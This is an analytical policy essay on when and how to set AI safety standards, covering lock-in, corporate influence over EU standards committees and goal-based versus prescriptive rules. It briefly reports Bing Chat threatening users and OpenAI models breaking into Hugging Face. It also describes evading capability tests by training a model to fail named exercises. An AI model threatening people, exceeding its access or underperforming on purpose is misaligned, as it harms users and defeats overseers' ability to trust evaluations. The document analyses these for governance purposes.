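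A second argument about habits comes from the history of the internet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, argues that early design choices can restrict policy for decades. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from a single year. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the vulnerabilities remained, and by the time the internet became commercial it was too late to secure its foundations.

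Bommasani and colleagues conclude that opportunities to build in safety don't last, and that if legislators do nothing, courts end up supervising the technology case by case, using laws written for other purposes.

The internet is an ambiguous example, however, because its protocols were an early written agreement, and they proved hard to change partly because everyone had built on them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) holds up the core protocols, TCP/IP, as a model of fast, open standard-setting that outpaced a more rigid rival, and warns that nobody can retrofit standards once corporate ones are entrenched. Setting the protocols quickly led to wide adoption but didn't make them secure. They are also compatibility standards, like those for plugs, and Bommasani and colleagues note that AI developers have more control over deployment than the internet's designers had. The history therefore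 supports thinking about safety early, but it doesn't guarantee that an early standard will be safe.

Companies' practices do become fixed without a standards committee, though perhaps less firmly than these writers suggest. A company can drop its own habit whenever it likes, but under a standard it must answer to auditors, customers and sometimes the law. The main benefit of writing a practice down is that outsiders can see it and object to it, even if nobody has to follow the document.

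### Starting before the need is plain

Standards also take a long time to produce, as O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the United States, a safety practice often becomes an informal agreement among companies, and then a formal standard, before it becomes law.

Some advocates of early standards feared that when legislators came to regulate very advanced AI, nobody would have turned good safety practices into standards in time. They doubted that existing bodies were suited to the job, and thought that improving them or creating new ones "would take several years". In their view, companies could not simply "tack on" standardisation after researchers had worked out how to make AI safe.

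Suppose it takes three years to build a suitable standards body and another three to write its first standard. If the work starts only when researchers have a method worth standardising, companies wait six years for the standard, compared with three if the body already exists. Building the body early doesn't commit anyone to a particular method, so it carries the least risk of lock-in of the early steps that advocates propose.

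"Several years" may be too pessimistic for a body that companies run themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one that could launch within months, but it would still have to write its standards and win outsiders' trust.

Cihon's 2019 report also argued for starting early because standards bodies become more political as the commercial stakes rise. His example was mobile telecommunications, where companies earn large sums from patents that a standard incorporates. In 2018 the US government blocked a foreign takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because it feared that China would gain influence over the 5G standard. AI standards were still much less contentious, and Cihon thought researchers could shape them more easily before that changed. Few were trying to do so, and of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into ISO and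 IEC's work on AI.

The second reason is that the market won't supply safety standards by itself. Manufacturers adopt a Wi-Fi standard because compatible products sell better. A pollution standard costs the polluter money and mostly benefits other people, so somebody has to enforce it. Cihon put safety in basic AI research in the same group as pollution and thought a standard for it was unlikely to appear without concerted effort. Waiting is therefore less likely to produce good practices, because companies have less reason to converge on a practice that mainly protects outsiders.

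Cihon proposed that committees start with a simple checklist rather than standardise everything at once. Researchers would complete it before a project, recording what the system should do, how they had made it robust, and how they would check it. He thought even tentative practices like this were better than no attention to safety, provided that nobody expected too much of them. But he wrote that a standard for measuring AI capabilities "cannot come ahead of fundamental research". The two sides agree on this point, because advocates of waiting think the science is weakest in measuring dangerous capabilities.

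AI capabilities are changing faster than most standards committees work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes significant shifts every few months and urgent industry demand for faster drafting. Even a committee that starts early therefore has to keep revising its draft.

### Amending a standard and amending a law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that standards bodies can update their documents more quickly than governments can change regulations, because they face less bureaucracy and fewer legal hurdles. Cihon similarly notes that ISO and the engineers' association IEEE have formal procedures for revising standards as knowledge advances. On this view, legislators who want to require something should refer to a standard and let experts maintain it.

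Legislatures sometimes move faster than standards committees. California enacted SB 53 about a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, sooner than a committee usually finishes an international standard. The advantage of standards is probably that a committee's job includes maintaining the document, while a legislature may not return to the subject for a decade. That advantage disappears if a law names a particular edition of the standard.

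Economic research offers some support for preferring standards to regulation while a field is unsettled, but the evidence is mixed. Using a survey of German companies, Blind, Petersen and Riillo found that in highly uncertain markets, regulation was associated with less efficient innovation and formal standards with more efficient innovation, while the reverse held in markets with little uncertainty. But the Innovation Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025), a review of the empirical literature, concludes that standards may restrict both radical innovation and efficiency in volatile or evolving markets. Neither study is a strong reason to favour early safety standards, because both concern innovation in general rather than safety and their findings differ on the kind of market that AI companies are in.

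O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that standards bodies have drawbacks, including slow procedures and a built-in preference for uniformity over experimentation. They want a new body that could start or update a standard very rapidly and would state how much each standard reduces the worst risks. It would also forbid companies to conclude that a system is safe merely because they have completed a checklist. That last rule addresses the danger that companies will treat a minimum standard as a maximum, although a rule against complacency is hard to enforce.

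### Who has to produce the evidence

Waiting for better evidence favours whoever benefits from the present situation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence can also prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers even advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

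The argument for waiting depends on people learning something during the delay. But if companies have no duty to record and report problems, legislators could wait three years and know little more than when they started.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, as a duty to print nutritional information does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen goals, including registering frontier models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February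 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals, and the United Kingdom and the United States had each met one.

Some who argue for early standards also compare recent calls for more evidence, including Lofgren's letter against SB 1047, with statements from past debates over tobacco and climate change. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries did exploit scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular request is wrong. Some people who advocate waiting want AI regulation to succeed.

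Process rules can cause lock-in too. One of the fifteen goals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, which would encourage developers to copy one another. Another would have government institutes collect best practices and encourage developers to follow them. A duty to assess risks lets developers choose their method only until a regulator has to decide whether an assessment is good enough. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of extra paperwork negligible compared with the risks from AI. They may be right about the paperwork, but they don't account for the harm of companies converging on one method.

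The two sides disagree mainly about rules that name a particular test or safeguard, and are closer on reporting than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic wanted the publication of safety frameworks to be mandatory but argued against prescribing their content. Rishi Bommasani called for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies in a 2024 article he led, then helped lead the writing of the California report, which recommends transparency and incident reporting.

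### Leaders and followers

Cihon later qualified his case in a comment on the forum post, writing that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard", the organisations that develop best practices in the first place. Standards mostly spread those practices to everybody else. He did not think this ruled out using standards for the safety of advanced AI, but doing so would depart from the usual pattern.

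How much this matters depends on which models are dangerous. Suppose one leading developer and five followers each build a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 11 percent. A standard that cuts each follower's risk to 0.5 percent but leaves the leader's unchanged lowers the total to about 4 percent. But if only the first model of its kind is dangerous, because society has adapted by the time the followers catch up, the total risk is 2 percent with or without the standard.

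However, the company with the most capable model may not have the best safety practices. A standard based on the most careful company's methods could improve the practices of a more capable but less careful rival, if something makes the rival comply. Cihon's caveat applies most strongly to a company that leads in both capability and safety, because it is working on problems that nobody, including a standards committee, has solved.

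The caveat also makes lock-in a little less worrying. If the leaders do more than the standard requires, they can keep looking for better methods while the followers use an older one. This no longer holds if complying uses up the leaders' testing budgets or gives them legal protection for doing no more than the standard requires. Cihon also suggested regularly surveying experts on which practices are mature enough to standardise. The results would give committees a reason to hold off on standardising some methods, and would give companies a public record of how confident experts were in the others.

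### Delay against correction

The choice between waiting and agreeing early comes down to two costs. Each measures the extra harm compared with having a good standard from the start:

- **Waiting:** the extra harm per year with no standard, multiplied by the years of delay.
- **Agreeing early:** the chance that the early standard is poor, multiplied by the extra harm per year that a poor standard causes and by the years it takes to correct.

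Suppose that AI causes 10 units of harm a year without a standard, 4 under a good one and 12 under a poor one, because a poor standard gives false assurance and displaces better methods. Waiting three years guarantees a good standard, while an early standard has a 50 percent chance of being poor. Compared with having a good standard from the start, waiting causes 18 extra units of harm (6 a year for three years). Agreeing early causes an expected 4 extra units (half of 8) for each year that a poor standard would take to correct, so it is less harmful than waiting if correction would take less than four and a half years.

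| Years to correct a poor standard | Expected cost of agreeing early | Cost of waiting three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 32 | 18 |

Early agreement is better as long as people can correct a mistake within four and a half years. A consortium that revises its guidance every year would easily meet that limit, but correcting a formal international standard could take much longer. Someone can persuade a committee to start a revision before the next scheduled review. Otherwise, a committee that discovered a fault just after one review, waited five years for the next and then took three to rewrite the text would need eight years to correct it.

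The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If a poor standard causes 8 units of harm a year instead of the assumed 12, it is better than none, and early agreement is better than waiting for any correction time under nine years. Cihon had this situation in mind when he defended tentative practices, and it is most plausible for companies that currently do very little. The example also favors waiting by assuming that three years of research guarantee a good standard. If the delay only reduces the chance of a poor standard from 50 to 30 percent, the original break-even point rises from four and a half years to just over eleven, and if people learn nothing while they wait, early agreement is always better.

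Faster progress in AI, by contrast, makes slow correction more harmful. If all the harms in the original example double every year, a three-year delay causes 42 units of harm. A mistaken early standard causes 28 units if it takes three years to correct, but 60 if it takes four. The speed of AI progress, which supporters of early agreement often cite as a reason to act now, is an equally good reason to reject any standard that can't be revised quickly.

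Some of the harm may be irreversible, in which case revising the standard afterwards wouldn't undo it. But a catastrophe could happen either during the delay or because a poor test cleared a dangerous model, so irreversibility doesn't automatically favour acting early.

The time it takes to correct a standard includes the time to notice that it is failing, agree on a replacement and switch to it. Casper and colleagues' reporting rules would help people notice failures sooner. An incident report can reveal within weeks that a model passed the required test and then did what the test was supposed to rule out. Without such reports, a standards committee may not know that its standard is failing.

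## The objection that early standards protect established companies

Comparing the drawbacks of waiting and agreeing early assumes that the people who write and later correct a standard want it to work. Critics of industry-led standards doubt this. They think who writes a standard matters more than when, because a committee dominated by large companies will protect those companies whether it starts in 2026 or 2030. Neither more research nor quick revision by the same people would solve that problem.

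Timing probably still has some effect on who controls a standard's text. Cihon expected standards to become more political as the commercial stakes rose, which favours starting early. But early in a new field, few people outside the large companies have a worked-out method to propose.

### Writing existing practice into the standard

The simplest way for a company to benefit from an early standard is to persuade the committee to adopt the company's existing practices. The company then complies at almost no cost, while its competitors have to change. Its advocates may be sincere, since people who have spent years on a method often believe it is the best one.

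For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies with an existing internal policy submit it, Shrishak said, and so "can set the frame".

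The report's most detailed example concerns quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and also edited the European work on quality management.

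The international standard fitted the AI Act badly. It covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. It also defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the standard's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

The companies didn't get what they wanted. The European committee went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary, and the European Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for this part of the Act. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), in October 2026 a quality management standard became the first to receive official recognition under the Act. This is evidence that large companies don't have complete control. However, the dispute delayed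 the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that the delay was deliberate, but this hasn't been confirmed.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can even gain from a standard that costs it money, if the standard costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the general idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that starts a price war loses money at first and recovers it only if its rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival stays, because the rivals have to charge more or sell less.

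Suppose that a large developer sells 1,000 licences for a hiring tool at €10,000 each. Each licence costs it €6,000 to supply, so it makes a profit of €4 million. Its small rivals charge the same price but have costs of €10,000 per licence, so they just break even. A new standard then adds €2,000 per licence to the small rivals' costs and €200 to the large developer's. The rivals raise their price to €12,000, and the large developer does the same. Even if it loses 100 sales, it now makes €5,800 on each of 900 licences, or €5.22 million. It would therefore have good reason to support the standard, even though complying costs it €180,000.

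Safety rules can have this effect without anyone intending it, because some of their costs vary little with a company's size. In a 2021 study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. If two developers pay the same amount, the burden as a share of revenue is very different:

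| Cost | Small developer, revenue €2 million | Large developer, revenue €2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and first year, low estimate (€264,400) | 13.2% | 0.013% |
| Set-up and first year, high estimate (€401,400) | 20.1% | 0.020% |
| Each later year (€71,400) | 3.6% | 0.004% |

If the small developer normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, even the low estimate would wipe out its first year's profit.

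The example overstates the difference somewhat. A large developer has more products and staff to cover, so it would spend more than a small one, and the Act lets providers scale their systems to the size of their organisation. Companies that already have a quality management system would only have to adapt it. More importantly, the law itself requires such a system, so the standard adds only the difference in cost between the cheapest system that would satisfy the law and the one the standard describes. If that difference is €30,000, the standard adds 1.5 percent of the small developer's revenue rather than 13 or 20 percent.

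### Offering a mild standard to forestall a strict law

An industry that expects a strict law can offer a mild standard, hoping that legislators will then decide not to regulate it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) and found that it can make the public better off.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, but campaigners would have to spend 4 to get it passed, for a net gain of 6. If companies volunteer measures worth 7, the campaigners would gain only 3 more by pushing for the law, which is less than the 4 they would have to spend. The companies avoid the law, and the public ends up with 7 rather than 6.

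That result assumes that the public knows what the voluntary measures are worth and that companies will keep to them after the campaign ends. Either assumption could fail in AI safety. If the measures are worth 3 but everyone believes they are worth 7, the campaigners give up and the public is 3 worse off than if they had fought for the law.

There is some evidence that companies prefer mild AI standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders would rather have best-practice standards than enforceable requirements. Another expert said that lobbying had limited many international AI standards to recommendations. But this doesn't show that a mild standard has stopped a law. In Europe the AI Act came first, so a weak standard would undermine that law rather than prevent it. It would be stronger evidence if legislators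 started citing the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning as a reason not to legislate.

Critics sometimes accuse the same companies of wanting to burden their rivals and of wanting weak rules. These aims usually conflict, because weak rules are cheaper for small rivals to follow. Most of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaints are about standards that are too light, which is a worry about public protection more than about competition. A standard could harm both if it demanded a lot of paperwork but few results, because large companies would have the staff to do the paperwork and no company would have to make its products safer.

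### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 in 2021 to write AI standards. They don't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It then added people whom others described as members and a few from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, which together made up 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

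Corporate Europe Observatory's count relies on what people wrote about themselves and each other, and the group couldn't confirm every name. The count is also incomplete, since the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number above 300. With 300 members, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 26 percent, if none of the missing members came from either, to 78 percent, if all of them did. Consultants may also be overrepresented in the count, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from advertising a seat on the committee than a civil servant does, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership.

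The European Commission has given two different impressions of how many of the experts come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the group that industry was still the majority. In February 2026 it cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't report how many members had answered.

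Much of the disagreement could come from whether consultants are counted as corporate or independent. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample described themselves as independents, 62 percent of the sample would fall outside the corporate group. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders can't tell which classification is fairer.

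A headcount is a poor measure of influence because national delegations cast the votes on JTC 21's drafts. Some national bodies publish the membership of the committees that instruct these delegations, and the lists are firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees, and civil society has two of the 89 British members. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries raise the same point in a meeting and later realising that they all had the same line manager.

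Roberts and Ziosi heard similar accounts in interviews with 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper uses standards on bias in language models as its case. Several interviewees described large technology companies placing experts on multiple national committees, which matters at ISO and IEC because each country has one vote. One contrasted well-paid company staff who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Because the field is small, some people may have spoken to both sets of researchers, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

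The interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from JTC 21. These companies have no tradition of working in formal standards bodies and prefer faster-moving groups. JTC 21's work for the AI Act covers high-risk systems, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. The evidence therefore shows how established software companies behave in a formal committee, and applies to the leading AI laboratories only by analogy.

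Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should standardise well-understood, "trailing-edge" issues and leave detailed testing methods to industry consortia and government AI institutes. They warn that even the formal bodies' fast-track procedures are too slow for AI, and that these procedures risk corporate capture because drafts receive less scrutiny. This division makes sense for speed, but companies would still help write the tests for their own models through the consortia. Much would depend on whether the government institutes were strong enough to disagree with the companies.

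Bringing in more outsiders makes a committee more representative, but the committee may then take longer to write a standard. Some interviewees said that new participants, who couldn't attend consistently, had reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It based its legal argument on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

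The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission officially lists the finished standard, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it didn't have the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission therefore can't readily check which companies' employees wrote the standards it approves.

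The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open. Her office announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

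Both sides can cite this outcome as support. Anjinho was judging the Commission's conduct, so her decision doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

### The defence of industry authors

The European Commission defends the companies' role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to this work, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

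This is a good argument for having companies' engineers on the committee, but a much weaker one for keeping their employers' names private, since disclosure excludes nobody. Outsiders can also check the experts' work to some extent. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. But reviewers of a finished draft are less likely to notice a better method that nobody proposed.

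Another defence is that the committee is more open than companies acting on their own. A developer can write its safety framework without consulting anyone. CEN and CENELEC have to publish their drafts for public comment, and people can respond without belonging to a national standards body, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. A draft that will help determine how companies test for bias opened for comment in October 2026. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. The organisation can't vote on the final text, but leading the group gives it considerable influence over what reaches a vote.

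The committee does better on this comparison, but its output also has more force. A harmonised standard becomes the easiest way for every provider to comply, whereas a company's private framework binds nobody else. Because such a standard is close to law, it is reasonable to expect more openness from the people who write it.

Small firms can also gain from clear rules. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business organisations described standards as a tool for competitiveness and growth. They objected to an EU proposal that they feared would narrow their role in setting standards, but not to standards themselves. Such organisations receive EU money for this work, so they have an interest in continuing it, but the resulting standards also affect their members.

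Suppose a small developer would have to spend €100,000 on lawyers and consultants to show that its method satisfied the law without a standard, but only €40,000 to follow one. A large competitor whose practice is already in the standard might pay nothing and so keep an advantage, but the standard would still save the small developer €60,000. Yoo adds that standards can clarify which company in a supply chain is responsible for which task. That could help a small firm sell one component without taking responsibility for the whole system.

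### Telling entrenchment from participation

Large companies would take part in standard-setting whether they wanted to protect themselves or to share what they know, so their participation doesn't show which motive they have. A researcher could learn more by collecting the amendments proposed to a draft, recording who proposed each one, and comparing how often the committee accepted amendments from large companies and from everyone else.

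Acceptance rates for amendments could mislead, because experienced participants write amendments that are easier to accept. It would be better to look at amendments that threatened large companies' interests, such as one allowing a cheaper test that works equally well. If a committee rejected several of these without a technical reason, after objections from delegates who all worked for one company, that would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment than any membership count. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies involved, so the minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory requested could help outsiders look for this evidence.

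Changes in market entry would show whether a standard had kept competitors out. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that the number of new apps entering Google's app store fell by about half after the EU's data protection law took effect. But a fall in entry shows that a rule was costly, not that established companies wrote it for their own benefit. For an AI standard, researchers would also have to separate its effect from that of the law behind it, perhaps by comparing products for which a standard was available with products that had to meet the same law without one. It is too early to make that comparison because the first AI Act standard received official recognition only in October 2026.

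## The proposal to fix safety goals and leave methods open

A fourth position falls between waiting and agreeing on standards early. Its supporters want legislators to make safety goals compulsory now and let developers decide how to meet them, while regulators watch closely. One attraction is that a large company gains little from shaping a standard that names no methods.

The fullest version of this proposal is in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter written mostly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. The chapter compares a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. The limit is a prescriptive rule, which tells people exactly what to do. Drivers can check their speedometers to see whether they are complying, but 70 miles an hour is too fast in fog. The instruction is closer to a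 goal-based requirement, which leaves the method open. It covers fog without amendment, but a driver and a police officer may disagree about what was reasonable.

For frontier AI, the goal might be for developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Before each release, a regulator could demand a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have the power to correct poor practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently recruit experts to do this work. Requirements would probably become more specific as best practices emerged.

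Legislators can state a goal before anybody knows the best way to reach it, and developers keep a reason to look for better methods.

### How much detail, and who supplies it

Schuett and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing how specific each requirement should be. Policymakers first decide the maximum level of detail, based on how well experts understand the risk, whether anybody knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. Poor understanding favours setting a goal. A need for legal certainty usually favours a rule, and so do conflicting interests, unless a regulator can supervise the companies closely.

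Policymakers then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. They consider who has the expertise, who can update the text easily enough, whose incentives fit the goal, and whether the delegating body can oversee the work. A regulator might refuse to leave the details to an industry-dominated committee, or might keep the power to decide whether following the committee's standard counts as compliance, as the European Commission does with harmonised standards.

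The answers can conflict, and the procedure has no weights for combining them. Schuett and colleagues call it a rather coarse tool, and two careful officials could apply it to the same practice and disagree. Their own results cover the nine safety practices that the UK government listed before the 2023 summit:

| Practice | Detail recommended for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Low | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
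| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Low | The science is new, and the best methods differ between models |
| Reporting information about models | High | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including protection against theft of the model | Medium | Security agencies have useful experience, but attacks specific to AI are uncertain |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | High for ordinary software flaws, lower for flaws in models | Software companies have working programmes, but often nobody knows how to fix a model |
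| Labels on AI-generated content | Fairly high | Developers can adapt existing standards |
| Research on AI risks | Low | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | The best techniques will probably change |
| Checks on training data | Low | Nobody knows the full range of risks from a dataset |

The proposal is therefore less vague than its reputation suggests. Its position on reporting matches that of Casper and colleagues, who wanted rules requiring developers to record and disclose problems to come before rules on what they may build.

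The recommendation on labels is the least convincing. Schuett and colleagues favour fairly specific requirements because standards already exist, though they acknowledge that watermarks (hidden signals in AI-generated content) don't reliably survive tampering. The EU has since given developers more choice. Gao Ya reports in the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026) that companies have had to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on sale. OpenAI uses two systems, one of them Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. If a better mark appears, developers can switch to it without waiting for legislators.

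### One requirement, written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to find out whether their models could help someone break into computer systems. It could write the requirement at four levels of detail:

| Requirement | What ages | What an auditor can check | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use adequate methods to test models for dangerous capabilities. | Almost nothing | That the developer ran some test and can defend it | Run a weak test and call it adequate |
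| 2. Before each release, run capability tests and simulated attacks, involve an independent party, and consider the results when deciding whether to release. | The emphasis on release, if models become dangerous during development | That each step took place | Carry out every step badly, for instance by giving the outsiders two days |
| 3. Show that an independent team, with four weeks and the tools customers use, cannot get the model to complete any hacking task that the developer reported as beyond it. | The four-week limit | The result, by watching or repeating the challenge | Hire an unskilled team, or report only very hard tasks as beyond the model |
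| 4. Run the 2026 edition of a named set of 100 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each and only the listed tools. Add safeguards if the model solves 40 or more. | The exercises, the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark | Nearly everything, from the test logs | Train the model to fail those exercises |

A year later, the developer tests its next model. The model solves 35 exercises with the listed tools and 55 with the better tools that customers now use. Under the fourth wording, the developer reports 35 and adds no safeguards, and an auditor confirms that it complied. Under the third wording, the independent team would use the new tools and would probably discover the extra ability. The second wording would allow a careless developer to comply by testing with the old tools, though a careful one would use the new ones. Under the first wording, a regulator could reject the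 old tools as inadequate, but only if its staff knew how much difference the new ones made.

For now, Schuett and colleagues would choose something like the first or second wording, even in voluntary standards. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that leading developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for requiring tests, but it doesn't show how developers should run them.

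The third wording doesn't fit neatly on their single scale from abstract to specific, because it specifies the result exactly but leaves the method mostly open. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* draws a similar distinction. An insurer can ask whether an AI agent has any safeguards against attempts to make it break its rules, or measure how many of those attempts succeed. Schuett and colleagues suggest such targets for preventing misuse. A standards body could set a required level of resistance to attack and let developers choose the technique.

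Exact targets can be gamed. Volkswagen met emissions limits by designing diesel cars that recognised the official test and ran more cleanly during it. An AI developer could likewise concentrate on whatever the target measures. Targets are also hard to set when researchers can't yet say how much resistance is enough.

### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions and accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if any of them is wrong:

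1. Experts understand the risks from frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Frontier developers are in the best position to invent better practices.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.
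7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Evidence from 2026 still supports the claims that the risks are poorly understood and the practices are new. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on their prompts and tools. In 2023 the UK government thought that predefined tests were unlikely to detect every identified risk reliably, and that caution still applies.

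However, a practice can be new and still specific enough to audit. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents in businesses, lists particular safeguards against false answers and sets pass marks for tests. It doesn't cover the companies that build the underlying models, so it is only modest evidence that anyone could write equally detailed rules for dangerous capabilities.

Developers are probably the best source of new testing methods, because they know their own models and can give their researchers unrestricted access. This is less true of management methods. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers should divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. It draws on best practices from other safety-critical industries, which people can learn from without access to a frontier model.

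The assumption about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't clearly favour goals over detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although several catalogues of AI risks exist. That might reflect weak incentives, or uncertainty about how to do it well. Schuett and colleagues can't say which approach is better when incentives are weak. A company that would abuse the freedom to choose its methods might also look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

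A developer's ability to cope with uncertainty depends on its size. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks €300 million, or 3 percent, while one with a turnover of €50 million risks €15 million, or 30 percent. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers can cope, which is reasonable for the handful of companies worth billions that they had in mind. But a small newcomer to the frontier would face the same vague duties with fewer lawyers and a larger share of its turnover at risk, so even a standard that names no methods could help established companies.

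Regulators still have limited expertise and information, though those in the EU have gained considerable powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the riskiest models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The power to demand documents is also less useful when officials don't know what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog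 post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Can regulators judge what companies do?

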